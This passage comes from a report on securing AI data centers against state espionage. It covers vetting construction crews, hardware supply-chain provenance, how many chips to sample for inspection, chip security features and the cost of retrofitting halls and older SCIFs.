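The Abilene site, with about 3,000 workers from multiple organizations, is unusually large but operates in a typical way. *Where Construction Meets Security*, a trade magazine column by David Fortune, describes a typical campus with more than 1,000 contractors, several buildings at different stages and managers asking whether the work can go faster. According to ThinkSet (2026), a consulting firm's magazine, the most important factor in these projects is certainty about the date the data center will be ready for service. A security manager will therefore find it hard to hold up a concrete pour for a late observer.

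The number of workers on site on any one day also understates how many people need checking. If a site has 3,000 workers for two years and each stays six months on average, about 12,000 people work there in total.

Most of the people who build a data center don't work for the owner or even for the main contractor. The main contractor hires an electrical firm, which hires a smaller firm, which may bring in temporary workers for a busy month. The owner's security staff may know the first firm well but have never heard of the last. Locksmith Ledger's *Growing Opportunities in Data Center Security* mentions sites with too few guards and access badges that still work after their holders have finished the job. An owner can fix the badges in an afternoon by making each one expire with the worker's contract. Getting a reliable list of names from every subcontractor takes much longer, and the owner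 needs to require it in the contract with the main contractor.

Some of these checks are harder to do on workers from abroad. About a quarter of construction workers in the United States are immigrants. Many are citizens or permanent residents, who could work on a SCIF inside the country, but a private company can't easily check their earlier lives abroad. Manufacturers also send their own crews to install and repair specialized machines. In September 2025, US immigration agents detained about 475 people at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. More than 300 were South Korean, and many had come to install equipment. Data centers depend on large machines from foreign manufacturers, so an owner who bans foreign crews may have to wait for an American technician or lose the warranty.

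### Vetting the crew for the secure halls

Nobody seems to have published a count of American construction workers with security clearances. Some exist, because cleared firms rebuilt the Moscow embassy and others build SCIFs today. But clearances come through government work, and a private company can't simply request them for its welders. Government agencies must also upgrade their older SCIFs by the end of 2028, so they will compete for the same firms in the years when the Task Force wants AI companies to build. Clearing everyone on a 3,000-person site therefore looks unrealistic, and putting them all through a company's own highest level of vetting, with interviews and references for each, isn't much easier.

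The hall itself needs far fewer people. A continuous steel shield for the 300-rack hall has about 15,500 feet of seams. If a welder finishes 50 feet of tested seam a day, which is only a guess, the job would take one welder 310 working days, or 15 welders about a month. A one-gigawatt campus would have about 33 such halls, enough to keep about 41 welders busy for a year. With the electricians, pipefitters and observers who work on the same boundary, the total might be a few hundred people. A company could vet that many if it began about a year before it needed them.

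An owner could divide the work like this:

| Work | Who does it | How the owner controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices, roads, ordinary halls | Ordinary crews | Identity checks, searches at the gate |
| Chillers and generators outside the hall | Manufacturers' crews, including foreign ones | Escorts, no access to the hall |
| Foundations, slab and frame of a secure hall | Ordinary crews from known firms | Trained observers, photographs before each pour |
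| Pipes and cables inside a secure hall | Vetted crews where possible | Observers for everyone else |
| Shield, alarms, locks and every opening in the boundary | Vetted crews only | Inspected materials from locked storage, tests afterward |

The history of the Moscow embassy supports this approach, provided the protected area includes the surrounding structure. The 1972 agreement also tried to protect only the important part of the building, and it failed because the Soviets built the structure around and beneath the American rooms. The reconstruction used a better boundary and worked. Cleared Americans built the upper floors from the slab up and kept the lower part of the old building for other uses.

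When a data hall has a steel shield, a device in the concrete outside it picks up only the signals that get through the steel, and a transmitter inside can't easily reach a receiver outside. The openings for pipes and cables are the weak points, so the people who fit them need the most careful vetting.

An owner who hasn't yet decided whether a hall will ever hold protected weights can still afford some of these controls. Observers are more expensive, but photographs of the reinforcing steel and open walls, a complete list of workers, and receipts for the materials cost very little compared with the chips. The owner can add guards, alarms and even a shield later, but can photograph the inside of a slab only before the concrete sets.

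## Can the origin of the hardware be trusted and checked?

For equipment that staff can't buy at random, such as transformers and AI chips, the owner depends on provenance, the documented origin and handling of a component from manufacture to installation. A good record names the manufacturer and everyone who carried the part, stored it or opened its box. The country on the label is not enough, because a transformer assembled in one country can contain electronics from another.

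### Chips last for years, transformers for decades

Computing hardware includes AI chips (also called accelerators), servers, network cards, and the small controllers that manage the servers. Owners replace it every few years, so they can correct the purchase of a suspect chip at the next replacement. Transformers, switchgear, pumps and their control systems stay in place for decades, and a suspect transformer may outlast the company that bought it. According to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, more than half of the distribution transformers in the United States, about 40 million units, are past their expected service life.

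Most AI chips come from Taiwan. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe the two main steps in making them. Fabrication etches circuits into silicon, and packaging joins the finished pieces to one another, to memory and to power. Harris and Harris estimated that the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could fabricate about 11.5 million NVIDIA H100-type chips a year if it made nothing else. At the time it was mostly making iPhone chips. Almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so even a chip fabricated in Arizona would probably have gone there for packaging.

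Every server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It runs even when the server is off and can read the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. ASPEED, another Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of the world's supply, according to Harris and Harris. Every NVIDIA DGX server has an ASPEED controller, although the newer Blackwell systems put the controller on a replaceable module.

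Large transformers come from many countries, but buyers wait a long time for them. A 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited by POWER, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output. By May 2026, analysts at PwC reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). These waits are longer than it takes to build a data center's shell, so an owner may have to order the transformers before breaking ground. A new Hitachi Energy factory in Virginia is due to open in 2028, too late for most sites now under construction.

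Some equipment brokers told POWER that there is no real shortage and that buyers look in too few places. If they are right, an owner has more choice about where equipment comes from than the averages suggest, though a wider search probably means dealing with unfamiliar manufacturers.

The wait for new equipment weakens security. pv magazine reports that some developers pay extra for factory slots before they have settled on a site, so they choose the manufacturer before most projects have a security manager. Others refurbish old equipment. A refurbished transformer has had previous owners and repair crews, so its history is longer and harder to check.

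### The Gladstone report

Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. For their year-long investigation, they interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators. They write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that a saboteur could use as back doors. They list generators, backup power supplies and copper cables as similarly exposed.

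They also warn that China could slow American AI projects without tampering with any equipment. It could quietly send generators and transformers to its own data centers first, and American buyers would blame the delay on high demand. Long waits for replacement parts also make an attack on a single component more damaging. One attack that the brothers describe only in redacted form would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and disable a $2 billion facility. The site's security lead guessed that recovery would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Keeping a spare in a guarded warehouse would shorten the recovery, whoever made the original part.

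The evidence for tampering is weaker than the evidence for dependence. Harris and Harris state as a known fact that someone has installed back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers, but they cite a story from the television network CBN and give no technical findings. Much of their discussion of methods is redacted, so outsiders can't check it. Their interviewees include people who have planned attacks on similar facilities and are therefore good judges of what a state could do, but their experience isn't evidence of what China has done.

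Perrigo reported in his TIME article on the findings, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that many critical parts come mostly or exclusively from China and that several are on back order for years. Edouard Harris told him that dozens of sites could become "essentially stranded assets" because their owners couldn't upgrade them to the necessary security. OpenAI told Perrigo that some of the claims "appear outdated," but it was responding to a former researcher's account of weaknesses that could let thieves take its models, and it didn't discuss where its hardware comes from.

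### xAI's transformers

In late 2025, The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had bought 2,000 tons of Chinese-made transformers for Colossus, its data center in Memphis. The story relied on US customs data, first reported by OligarchWatch, showing shipments from Shanghai over at least a year. xAI had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense at the time. The company responded only with "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't dispute any particular shipment.

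The Daily Beast quoted a 2021 assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government on long-term threats. The council called China the leading supplier of advanced components for ultrahigh-voltage grids and judged that this "creates cyber vulnerability risks." Neither the assessment nor the customs data shows that anyone altered xAI's transformers.

The body of a transformer is mostly steel, copper and insulation, and it works without a computer. A remote attacker needs the electronics attached to it, such as sensors, cooling controls and the equipment that adjusts its voltage. An owner who can't find a non-Chinese transformer in time could still buy those electronics elsewhere and keep them off any outside network. That wouldn't remove a device hidden in the tank, but the device would have no easy way to receive a command.

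### Documented tampering and suspected risk

The clearest public case of tampering involves network equipment. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of attacks on medical and other electronics, describes how intelligence agencies intercepted shipments, implanted monitoring hardware and resealed the packages for delivery. This kind of tampering can happen even if the manufacturer's factory is secure, because it takes place in transit.

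| Equipment | On the public record | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Network equipment | Intelligence agencies opened shipments and added hardware | That agencies do the same to shipments for AI data centers |
| AI chips | Researchers with physical access copied whole models from unencrypted links | That a state has altered chips at the factory |
| Management controllers | One company makes about 70 percent of them | That a state has compromised that company |
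| Chinese transformers | Customs data show purchases for an AI data center | That those units contain back doors |

Harris and Harris consider TSMC "likely heavily infiltrated" by Chinese agents. They point to lawsuits from 2003 and 2004 that accused the founder of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and some of his employees of stealing TSMC's technology. Theft from a factory suggests that spies could get inside, but altering chips without anyone noticing is harder.

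An owner who waits for proof of a hardware back door may never get it, because victims seldom publish what they find and governments classify it. How seriously to take a suspicion depends on which attackers the owner is defending against. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), hardware back doors are not a concern in most security situations but become one against the most capable states. The paper gives the example of a data center that rival countries would both have to trust. They would need confidence in every company along the chip supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, and building that confidence might take years of joint work. An AI company at SL5 depends on the same suppliers and must defend against the same class of attacker.

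Hardware bought from a friendly country can still be compromised. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by taking over industrial controllers made by Siemens, a German company. Data centers use similar controllers to run their pumps and switchgear.

### Current US restrictions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and new models on the list can't get it. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the FCC used to list particular companies but now lists whole categories of foreign products. The FCC added drones in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots on July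 28.

Data centers use inverters to turn direct current from batteries and solar panels into alternating current. Mondaq's *Short-Circuited* reports that the July rule covered any foreign-made inverter that could communicate remotely, but that owners can keep using equipment they already have. On August 20, the FCC narrowed the rule to inverters designed to run in parallel with the utility grid. Devices that only turn alternating current into direct current are exempt, according to Mondaq's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*. A battery plant that sells power back to the grid is probably covered, while an ordinary backup system that feeds only the data hall probably isn't.

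The FCC also let manufacturers keep updating the software and firmware of devices it had already approved, according to Mondaq's *The FCC Reaches Deeper Into The Grid*. Updates fix security flaws, so banning them could have made installed inverters less safe. But an owner who accepts updates gives the manufacturer a way to change the device years after any inspection.

The Department of Commerce has a broader power to review and prohibit technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries such as China and Russia, under a rule that was due to take effect in February 2025 (Perkins Coie, *Department Of Commerce Adopts Final Rule Restricting Tech And Telecom Supply Chain*, 2025). IAPS wants Commerce to map which AI data center components come from China and then use this power to discourage companies from buying them there.

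None of these measures is a general ban on Chinese transformers in private data centers. The draft threat analysis that NIST published this July doesn't address them either. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, NIST left the supply chain and the control systems for power and cooling to a related initiative.

### The SL5 Standard's supply-chain controls

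Thiergart and colleagues mostly adopt NIST's existing guide to supply-chain risk, Special Publication 800-161, which some government contracts already require. Applied to a data center, their controls mean that the owner should:

- keep an inventory of suppliers, with what each one provides and how critical it is;
- assess all suppliers continuously and buy from lists of qualified manufacturers;
- write security requirements into contracts so that subcontractors must meet them too, and check suppliers four or five steps removed;
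- screen the people who develop critical components;
- inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

Most of this is paperwork that an owner can start at any time, but some of it gets harder with delay. A manufacturer has little reason to name its suppliers after the customer has paid, so the owner should ask while the order is still open.

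Thiergart and colleagues also want more than one supplier where possible. This works well for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. The paper requires two in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. But it works poorly for AI chips, because chips from different designers may be made in the same TSMC factory. The US government has a Trusted Foundry program for sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they work for the government.

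A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the component. No AI company could do that, and the brothers concede that perfect security is impossible. They recommend moving as much production as possible to the United States or its allies, which they expect to take years. They also want a simple, easily audited replacement for ASPEED's controllers.

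### How many units to inspect

The SL5 Standard calls for testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, but it doesn't give a sample size. The right size depends on how many units the owner thinks a spy may have altered.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a large shipment is altered and the owner inspects $n$ units at random. Each unit is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is

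$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To make that chance 95 percent, the owner needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of units altered | Inspections if each one always catches the flaw | Inspections if each one catches it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |

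The last column assumes that misses are random. If the inspectors' method can't detect a particular kind of alteration, inspecting a larger sample won't reveal it.

The formula also assumes that the shipment is much larger than the sample. The hypothetical 300-rack hall would hold 21,600 chips at 72 to a rack. If a spy has altered only one, the owner must inspect 95 percent of the chips, or 20,520, to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If ten are altered, inspecting about 5,600 is enough, and if 216 (one in 100) are altered, inspecting about 300 is enough.

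Random sampling is good at catching a spy who has to alter many chips, for example to corrupt calculations throughout the hall, but it can easily miss one who needs only a single device to transmit keys. The owner must choose the sample after delivery, because a supplier who knows which crates the inspectors will open can make sure those are clean.

If someone tampers with a chip's design by changing the pattern that the factory etches, every chip carries the change, so inspecting one is enough in principle. Comparing chips with each other won't reveal the change, since they are all the same. Inspectors need a trusted copy of the original design and equipment that can see billions of tiny features. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* lists optical imaging and electron microscopy as ways to find such changes, but describes them as impractical at the scale of mass deployment.

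Imaging the inner layers of a chip usually destroys it. The earlier estimate of $900 million for the hall's computing hardware works out to about $42,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking. Destroying 299 chips would cost about $12.5 million, or 1.4 percent of the hardware budget. A company that fears a top-priority state attack could afford that, but not the loss of 5,600 chips, a quarter of the hall.

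Transformers, by contrast, are few enough in a hall that the owner can inspect every one, and an inspector who visits the factory can look inside before workers close the tank. But if the inspector finds something suspicious, a replacement may take two and a half years, and an owner with no spare and a hall full of idle chips will be tempted to accept the manufacturer's explanation.

### Features that only the chip maker can add

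Designers have to build protections into a chip before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to require such protections in their purchase contracts.

The factory burns a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware and signs the result with that key, so another computer can verify that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. This process, called attestation, would expose a counterfeit swapped in during shipping, but not a change to the chip's circuits, because the altered chip would still have a valid key.

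**Memory isolation.** An AI chip takes commands from a host, the ordinary processor that runs the server. If the host can read the chip's memory, anyone who takes over the host can copy the model weights. The SL5 Standard requires the chip itself to block that access in a way that no command from the host can override.

Data should arrive at the chip encrypted, and the chip should encrypt it again before sending it to the host or other chips. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a 2021 attack in which researchers with physical access to a graphics chip extracted entire models from unencrypted traffic between the chip and its server.

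**Tamper resistance.** Model weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip while it calculates with them, so the chip should detect anyone opening or probing it. It may respond by erasing its secrets.

Together, these features reduce the number of suppliers the owner has to trust with the weights. If the chip hides its memory and encrypts its links, a compromised ASPEED controller shouldn't be able to read the model, although it might still be able to shut down the server. The owner still has to trust the chip's designer and the factory. Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker who modifies the chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.

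NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fell short of these requirements when the Task Force published its draft in March 2026. Their memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so the owner has to trust that processor too. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Current chips can't stop an attacker from combining operations that are harmless individually but leak data together. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC handles this by having the chip's firmware check the order of operations. An AI company could instead combine operations into larger blocks that it has checked for leaks, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software more complicated.

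Harris and Harris warned in April 2025 that designers were already finalizing the chips for 2026 and beyond, and predicted that secure versions would not be ready in time without large government incentives. One former military security specialist told them he wouldn't consider any AI chip safe from a state unless the NSA or CIA helped design it. Some chips have open designs that anyone can examine, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that they are far slower than the best AI chips. It also leaves open whether several layers of standard security could be enough even with insecure chips, in which case the security of the building and the network would matter more.

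Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available before the deadline. A large buyer can influence the next generation by making these features a condition of its orders, but a smaller buyer has to take what is on sale. An owner who opens a hall with Blackwell chips this year can add the missing hardware features only by replacing the chips.

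## Why is a finished data center hard to upgrade?

Replacing the chips does not change the hall around them, and by the time anyone wants to strengthen the hall, it is usually full of running machines.

Some obstacles are physical, and no amount of work on the building will overcome them. Many are financial, meaning the work is possible but expensive. Missing records are a third kind of obstacle, because the building may be sound but nobody can prove it. People who say an upgrade "can't be done" often mean that it would cost more than a new building, which an owner can check with a few estimates.

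### The price of a month's shutdown

Late work in a data hall often costs more in idle computers than in labor and steel. A simple way to price the idle time is to spread the cost of the hardware over the months the owner expects to use it. Epoch AI's typical figure for a one-gigawatt site is $30 billion of computing hardware. Over an assumed 60 months, that gives

$$\text{cost of one month} = \frac{\text{hardware cost}}{\text{useful life in months}} = \frac{\$30\ \text{billion}}{60} = \$0.5\ \text{billion}.$$

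The same division for the hypothetical 300-rack hall, with its $900 million of hardware, gives $15 million a month, or about $500,000 a day.

| Useful life of the hardware | One-gigawatt site, per month | 300-rack hall, per month | Pod of eight racks, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | $833 million | $25 million | $667,000 |
| 60 months | $500 million | $15 million | $400,000 |
| 72 months | $417 million | $12.5 million | $333,000 |

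The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center more than $500 million. For a site ten times the size, that works out to at least $417 million a month, so two quite different methods give estimates in the same range.

The formula gives every month of a chip's life the same value. A shutdown in the first year costs more than the table shows, because new chips lose their lead quickly, and a shutdown in the last year costs less. The formula also omits savings on electricity, but these are only about $44 million a month for a one-gigawatt site at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Its biggest omission is what the company would have done with the machines. A laboratory with spare capacity elsewhere can move the work and lose little, while one in a close race might refuse to stop at any price.

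### Under the racks and over them

The SL5 Standard's facilities chapter, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, requires the walls, floor and ceiling to form one continuous barrier. It also calls for defenses against stray signals to be "pre-engineered into construction to the maximum extent practicable." The word "practicable" leaves some room for later work, but the chapter doesn't specify how much.

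The floor of a finished hall is rarely a problem for keeping people out. According to *The Floor Question Is Settled*, a blog post by jasonagee on data center design, every named AI data center now operating stands on a concrete slab poured directly on the ground. Such a slab leaves no space for anyone to crawl underneath, but it also prevents builders from fitting a metal sheet there later. The post also notes that ICD 705 inspections favor floors with a space underneath that inspectors can reach.

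The owner has to put the metal on top of the slab, where the racks are. A full AI rack can weigh close to 4,000 pounds, according to REBusinessOnline, a real estate news site, so 300 of them weigh about 600 tons. Technicians have to disconnect each rack's power, coolant and fiber, roll it away, and put it back after others have welded and tested the floor. At the rate guessed earlier for welding a hall's shield, 15 welders could finish the floor in about eight working days, but emptying and refilling the hall would take far longer. The whole job is possible but very expensive, since the idle chips would cost $60 million if it took four months.

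A lot of equipment hangs from the roof of a data hall. If each of the 28 busways in the hypothetical hall runs 150 feet and hangs from a rod every 10 feet, the busways alone need 420 rods, not counting those for pipes, cable trays, lights and sprinklers. A metal ceiling below the roof needs a sealed hole for every rod, and the columns that hold up the roof also have to pass through it.

Drilling hundreds of anchors above live racks would also produce concrete fragments and particles. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities*, fragments of cracked concrete can get into computing equipment, and concrete particles in the cooling system can make machines overheat.

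Two earthquakes in July 2019 damaged the US Navy's air weapons station at China Lake, California, and the recovery program included about 330,000 square feet of space built to ICD 705. Dahms and Cartagena, of the office that managed the program, call such construction difficult in a new building and "extraordinarily challenging in existing buildings." Builders can adapt their methods to an existing building, but the shielding requirements for openings and structural elements stay the same.

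The materials cost little. Dahms and Cartagena price a 100-foot roll of the conductive tape that seals shielding foil at over $500. Taping the 15,500 feet of seams estimated earlier for the hall would take 155 rolls, or about $78,000, which is less than the cost of leaving the hall idle for four hours. The larger costs come from reaching the surfaces and redoing work that fails its test.

### Pipes and busways that already cross the boundary

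Builders can install a power filter in a new hall before anything depends on the busway, but in a running hall someone has to cut the power first. The hypothetical hall has 14 busways and 14 backups, so a crew could switch off the backups, fit their filters, move the load onto them and then do the other 14. The chips could keep running throughout, but the hall would have no backup power until the work was finished.

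The filters also have to handle uneven loads. ASHRAE's *Retrofit Modernization Strategies*, guidance from the main American association of heating and cooling engineers, warns that training causes power surges in which chips draw up to 50 percent more than their rated power. A filter sized for the hall's average current may therefore be too small.

Cooling pipes are harder to upgrade because they usually have no full backup. Suppose four pairs of pipes serve the racks, a fifth pair serves the air coolers, and a crew needs a week to put a nonconducting section into each pair. During the four weeks of work on the rack pipes, the hall runs at three-quarters of its capacity, which costs as much as shutting it down for one week. The whole hall then has to stop for the week of work on the fifth pair, because the memory and power supplies would overheat without the air coolers. The total loss is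 equivalent to about two weeks of full shutdown, or $7 million. This assumes that the original builders put valves between the pipes. Without them, the crew has to drain the entire loop each time.

Engineers do rework cooling in existing data centers. ASHRAE's guidance recommends adding liquid cooling for the chips and keeping the old air-cooling system for the remaining 10 to 30 percent of the heat. Adding equipment next to a working system is easier than breaking into that system, but many owners avoid even the easier work. Industry leaders told Bisnow, a commercial real estate news site, that owners almost never retrofit older data centers for AI. Their reasons were about capacity, so this is only indirect evidence about security work, but the same pipes and cables would be in the way.

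Parts can also take longer to arrive than to install. Bryan Construction, which builds SCIFs, gives waits of up to a year for soundproof doors and power filters on its page *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play*. Owners who ordered filters the day they decided to move to SL5 could miss the Task Force's six-month target before electrical work began. Buying the filters early and storing them would solve this, and they cost little compared with idle chips.

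### Space, height and weight

Enclosing each pod avoids lining the whole hall, but the enclosures take up room that the designers may have planned to use for something else. Suppose the aisle between two rows of racks is four and a half feet wide, just enough for a rack four feet deep to roll out. If the frame and panels of an enclosure take six inches from each side, the aisle shrinks to three and a half feet, and a technician has to dismantle part of an enclosure to replace a rack. In a hall with wider aisles, the same enclosures would be inconvenient, but racks could still roll out.

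Height is a similar problem. The roof of an enclosure has to fit under the lowest pipe or cable tray, and builders tend to hang those close above the racks to keep the connections short. The hypothetical hall may therefore have little room for a roof, even though its ceiling is 25 feet high and its racks are only seven and a half feet tall.

Weight rarely prevents an owner from adding pod enclosures. By MIRI's figure, a pod of eight racks needs 68 square meters of panels. In steel one millimeter thick, those panels weigh about 1,200 pounds, not counting frames and doors. The racks inside weigh 32,000 pounds, so the panels add less than 4 percent.

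A steel ceiling three millimeters thick weighs nearly 5 pounds per square foot, or about 72 tons if it covers a whole 30,000-square-foot hall. A light industrial roof may not have the spare capacity to hold it, in which case the owner would have to add columns among the racks.

Converted buildings vary widely in how much weight their floors can hold. A 4,000-pound rack puts about 500 pounds on each square foot beneath it, but the average over the whole hall, including the aisles, is 40 pounds per square foot. According to STRUCTURE magazine, the usual American design standard for computer rooms with raised floors is 100 pounds per square foot, or a single load of 2,000 pounds. REBusinessOnline reports that old factories and warehouses can often hold 250 pounds per square foot or more, while older office buildings may hold only 50. An office building that already needed new steel to support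 the racks probably can't hold much more weight.

### Land that stays where it is

Distance from the road is the most obvious physical obstacle. Few owners can move a highway, and a neighbor can refuse to sell land at any price. Owners can pay for a stronger wall or a barrier at the curb, but the State Department still had to replace embassies that stood too close to the street.

The site plan becomes hard to change even before construction. In *The Cost of Adding Security Too Late in Data Center Design*, Bekisz (2025) writes that this happens after the early design stages. By then, the local authorities have approved and permitted the plan, so wider setbacks, earth banks or stronger fences require new drawings and new approvals. Moving a loading dock can force engineers to recheck the whole structure. Bekisz works for a consultancy that sells early security advice, and he gives no figures,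 but his account of permits is believable because it applies to any late change.

On a tight plot, fixing the site can become expensive well before any concrete is poured, because a developer who adds 50 feet to the setback in the plans may have to shrink the building or submit it for approval again.

### Landlords and shared plant

A company that rents its data hall needs the landlord's permission to rebuild it. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) advises defense contractors to read the "alterations" clause of their lease, because the landlord's consent may take time. An upgrade also costs more per year when less time is left on the lease. A $30 million upgrade costs $3 million a year over ten years, but $10 million a year over three. When the lease ends, the landlord keeps the improvements, unless the lease requires the tenant to remove them.

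Stolley and colleagues, who are lawyers, also advise tenants to negotiate approval of future upgrades before they sign a lease, along with a right to leave if the building can't support the upgrades. This costs nothing at the start, whereas a tenant who asks halfway through the lease has to pay the landlord's price or move.

Landlords have a reason to agree to security upgrades, since accredited space attracts government tenants. But even with a willing landlord, a tenant that shares chillers with other tenants can't put the chiller controls inside its own Red Zone or choose who maintains them. It can install separate cooling if the site has enough room and power.

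A lease is therefore mostly a financial obstacle, with the complication that a third party can say no.

### Missing records

At China Lake, the security team spent most of its time on documentation. It recorded every security feature in writing and in photographs, and logged every use of an electronic device on the site. The office stored thousands of pictures, each tagged with the exact location it showed. An inspector who doubts a joint inside a wall there can look up what it was like before it was covered.

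An ordinary developer has no reason to do any of this. A finished data center may come with drawings, invoices and a list of main contractors, but no record of who had access to the walls while they were open. The owner can measure how much signal gets through a wall and X-ray parts of it, but a device could still be hidden there even if these tests find nothing. The United States replaced part of its Moscow embassy even after the Soviets had handed over plans of the listening devices in it.

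Money can make up for missing records in some parts of the building but not others. If a documented crew lines the hall with new steel, the history of the old walls matters much less. But replacing the slab and frame means demolishing the hall, so their missing records are as permanent a problem as a lack of land.

### What it takes to add each protection

Security equipment is among the easiest parts of a data center to upgrade. *Strategies to Upgrade or Retrofit Existing Data Center Security Systems*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, treats upgrades in older buildings as routine, provided that the owner fits new systems carefully into the old ones to limit disruption. The table is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, and its idle times are rough estimates for the 300-rack hall.

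| Protection | What the owner has to do later | Main obstacle | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras, fence sensors | Hire staff, fit equipment | Financial | None |
| Pairs of vetted staff, escorts | Vet enough people | Financial | None |
| Stronger walls against intruders | Add a layer on the outer face | Financial | None |
| Power filters | Wait up to a year for parts, then fit one set of busways at a time | Financial | None, with a full backup set |
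| Entry vestibules | Find floor space in front of each door | Physical in a narrow corridor | Little |
| Nonconducting sections in pipes | Shut pipes in turn | Financial | About two weeks |
| Pod enclosures | Fit panels and filters around each pod | Physical in narrow aisles | Days or weeks for each pod |
| Air coolers inside the hall | Find floor space, lay pipes, seal the old ducts | Physical in a full hall | Weeks |
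| Shield above the racks | Seal around hundreds of rods, perhaps add columns | Financial, or physical if nothing can carry the weight | Weeks to months |
| Shield below the racks | Move every rack | Financial | Months |
| Security features inside chips | Buy new chips | Financial | Until new chips arrive, if the owner won't run the old ones |
| Distance from a road | Buy land, or move | Physical | Not applicable |
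| Known history of slab and frame | Demolish and rebuild | Evidential | Until a new hall opens |

Physical obstacles are the main difficulty in only a few rows, and most of those depend on the hall's layout. The first four rows need no shutdown.

### The US government's experience with old SCIFs

The largest precedent for upgrading secure buildings is the government's own stock of sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies uniform requirements to all of the intelligence agencies' SCIFs and covered existing ones from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) explained that the aim was to let agencies accept one another's rooms, including existing ones. Under the directive's original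 text, ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs*, a waiver request had to include a recommendation on whether other agencies should still use the room.

By late 2024 the results were mixed. According to the National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Report* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security told a committee of officials and contractors that all 204 of its SCIFs complied. The minutes don't record how many had needed upgrades or what the upgrades cost. At the same meeting, Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman complained that there was no government-wide policy for applying ICD 705 and the TEMPEST rules, and doubted that the government could find enough TEMPEST specialists.

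INSA's *Building a Secure Tomorrow*, a memo from an intelligence trade association to the incoming administration, reported that agencies had begun reviewing older accreditations without clearly explaining the new requirements. This imposed "significant costs" on contractors whose approved, working rooms no longer passed. The contractors had to absorb those costs first because, as AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, points out, a contractor owns both its SCIF and the security features in it.

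The January 2025 order to upgrade older SCIFs by the end of 2028 also covered the similar rooms that house restricted military programs, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their rooms were worth the investment.

That deadline no longer applies across the government. On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew its requirement that owners file upgrade plans, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an analysis by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Contractors had planned their spending around 2028, but now each program or sponsoring agency sets its own expectations. The center also said that it will revise the standard and that the new version will apply to accredited rooms too. Until then, version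 1.5.1 of the specifications remains in force.

Stolley and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the updated ICD 705 already required shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, so "many (if not most)" existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. But if version 1.5.1 still governs, whether a room needs shielding depends on the government's specialist, and a sound older room may not need to be rebuilt yet.

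Nobody outside the government can work out how much of the upgrade is finished. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that the number of SCIFs is classified, and nobody seems to have published totals for rooms upgraded, waivers granted or money spent. The engineer Foerschler writes that there are thousands of SCIFs. Fisher counts more than 10,000 secure areas of all types in private companies, but most are probably simpler rooms for ordinary classified work. The National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* records that the committee closed the contractors' earlier request for compliance timelines because the contractors were no longer asking for them.

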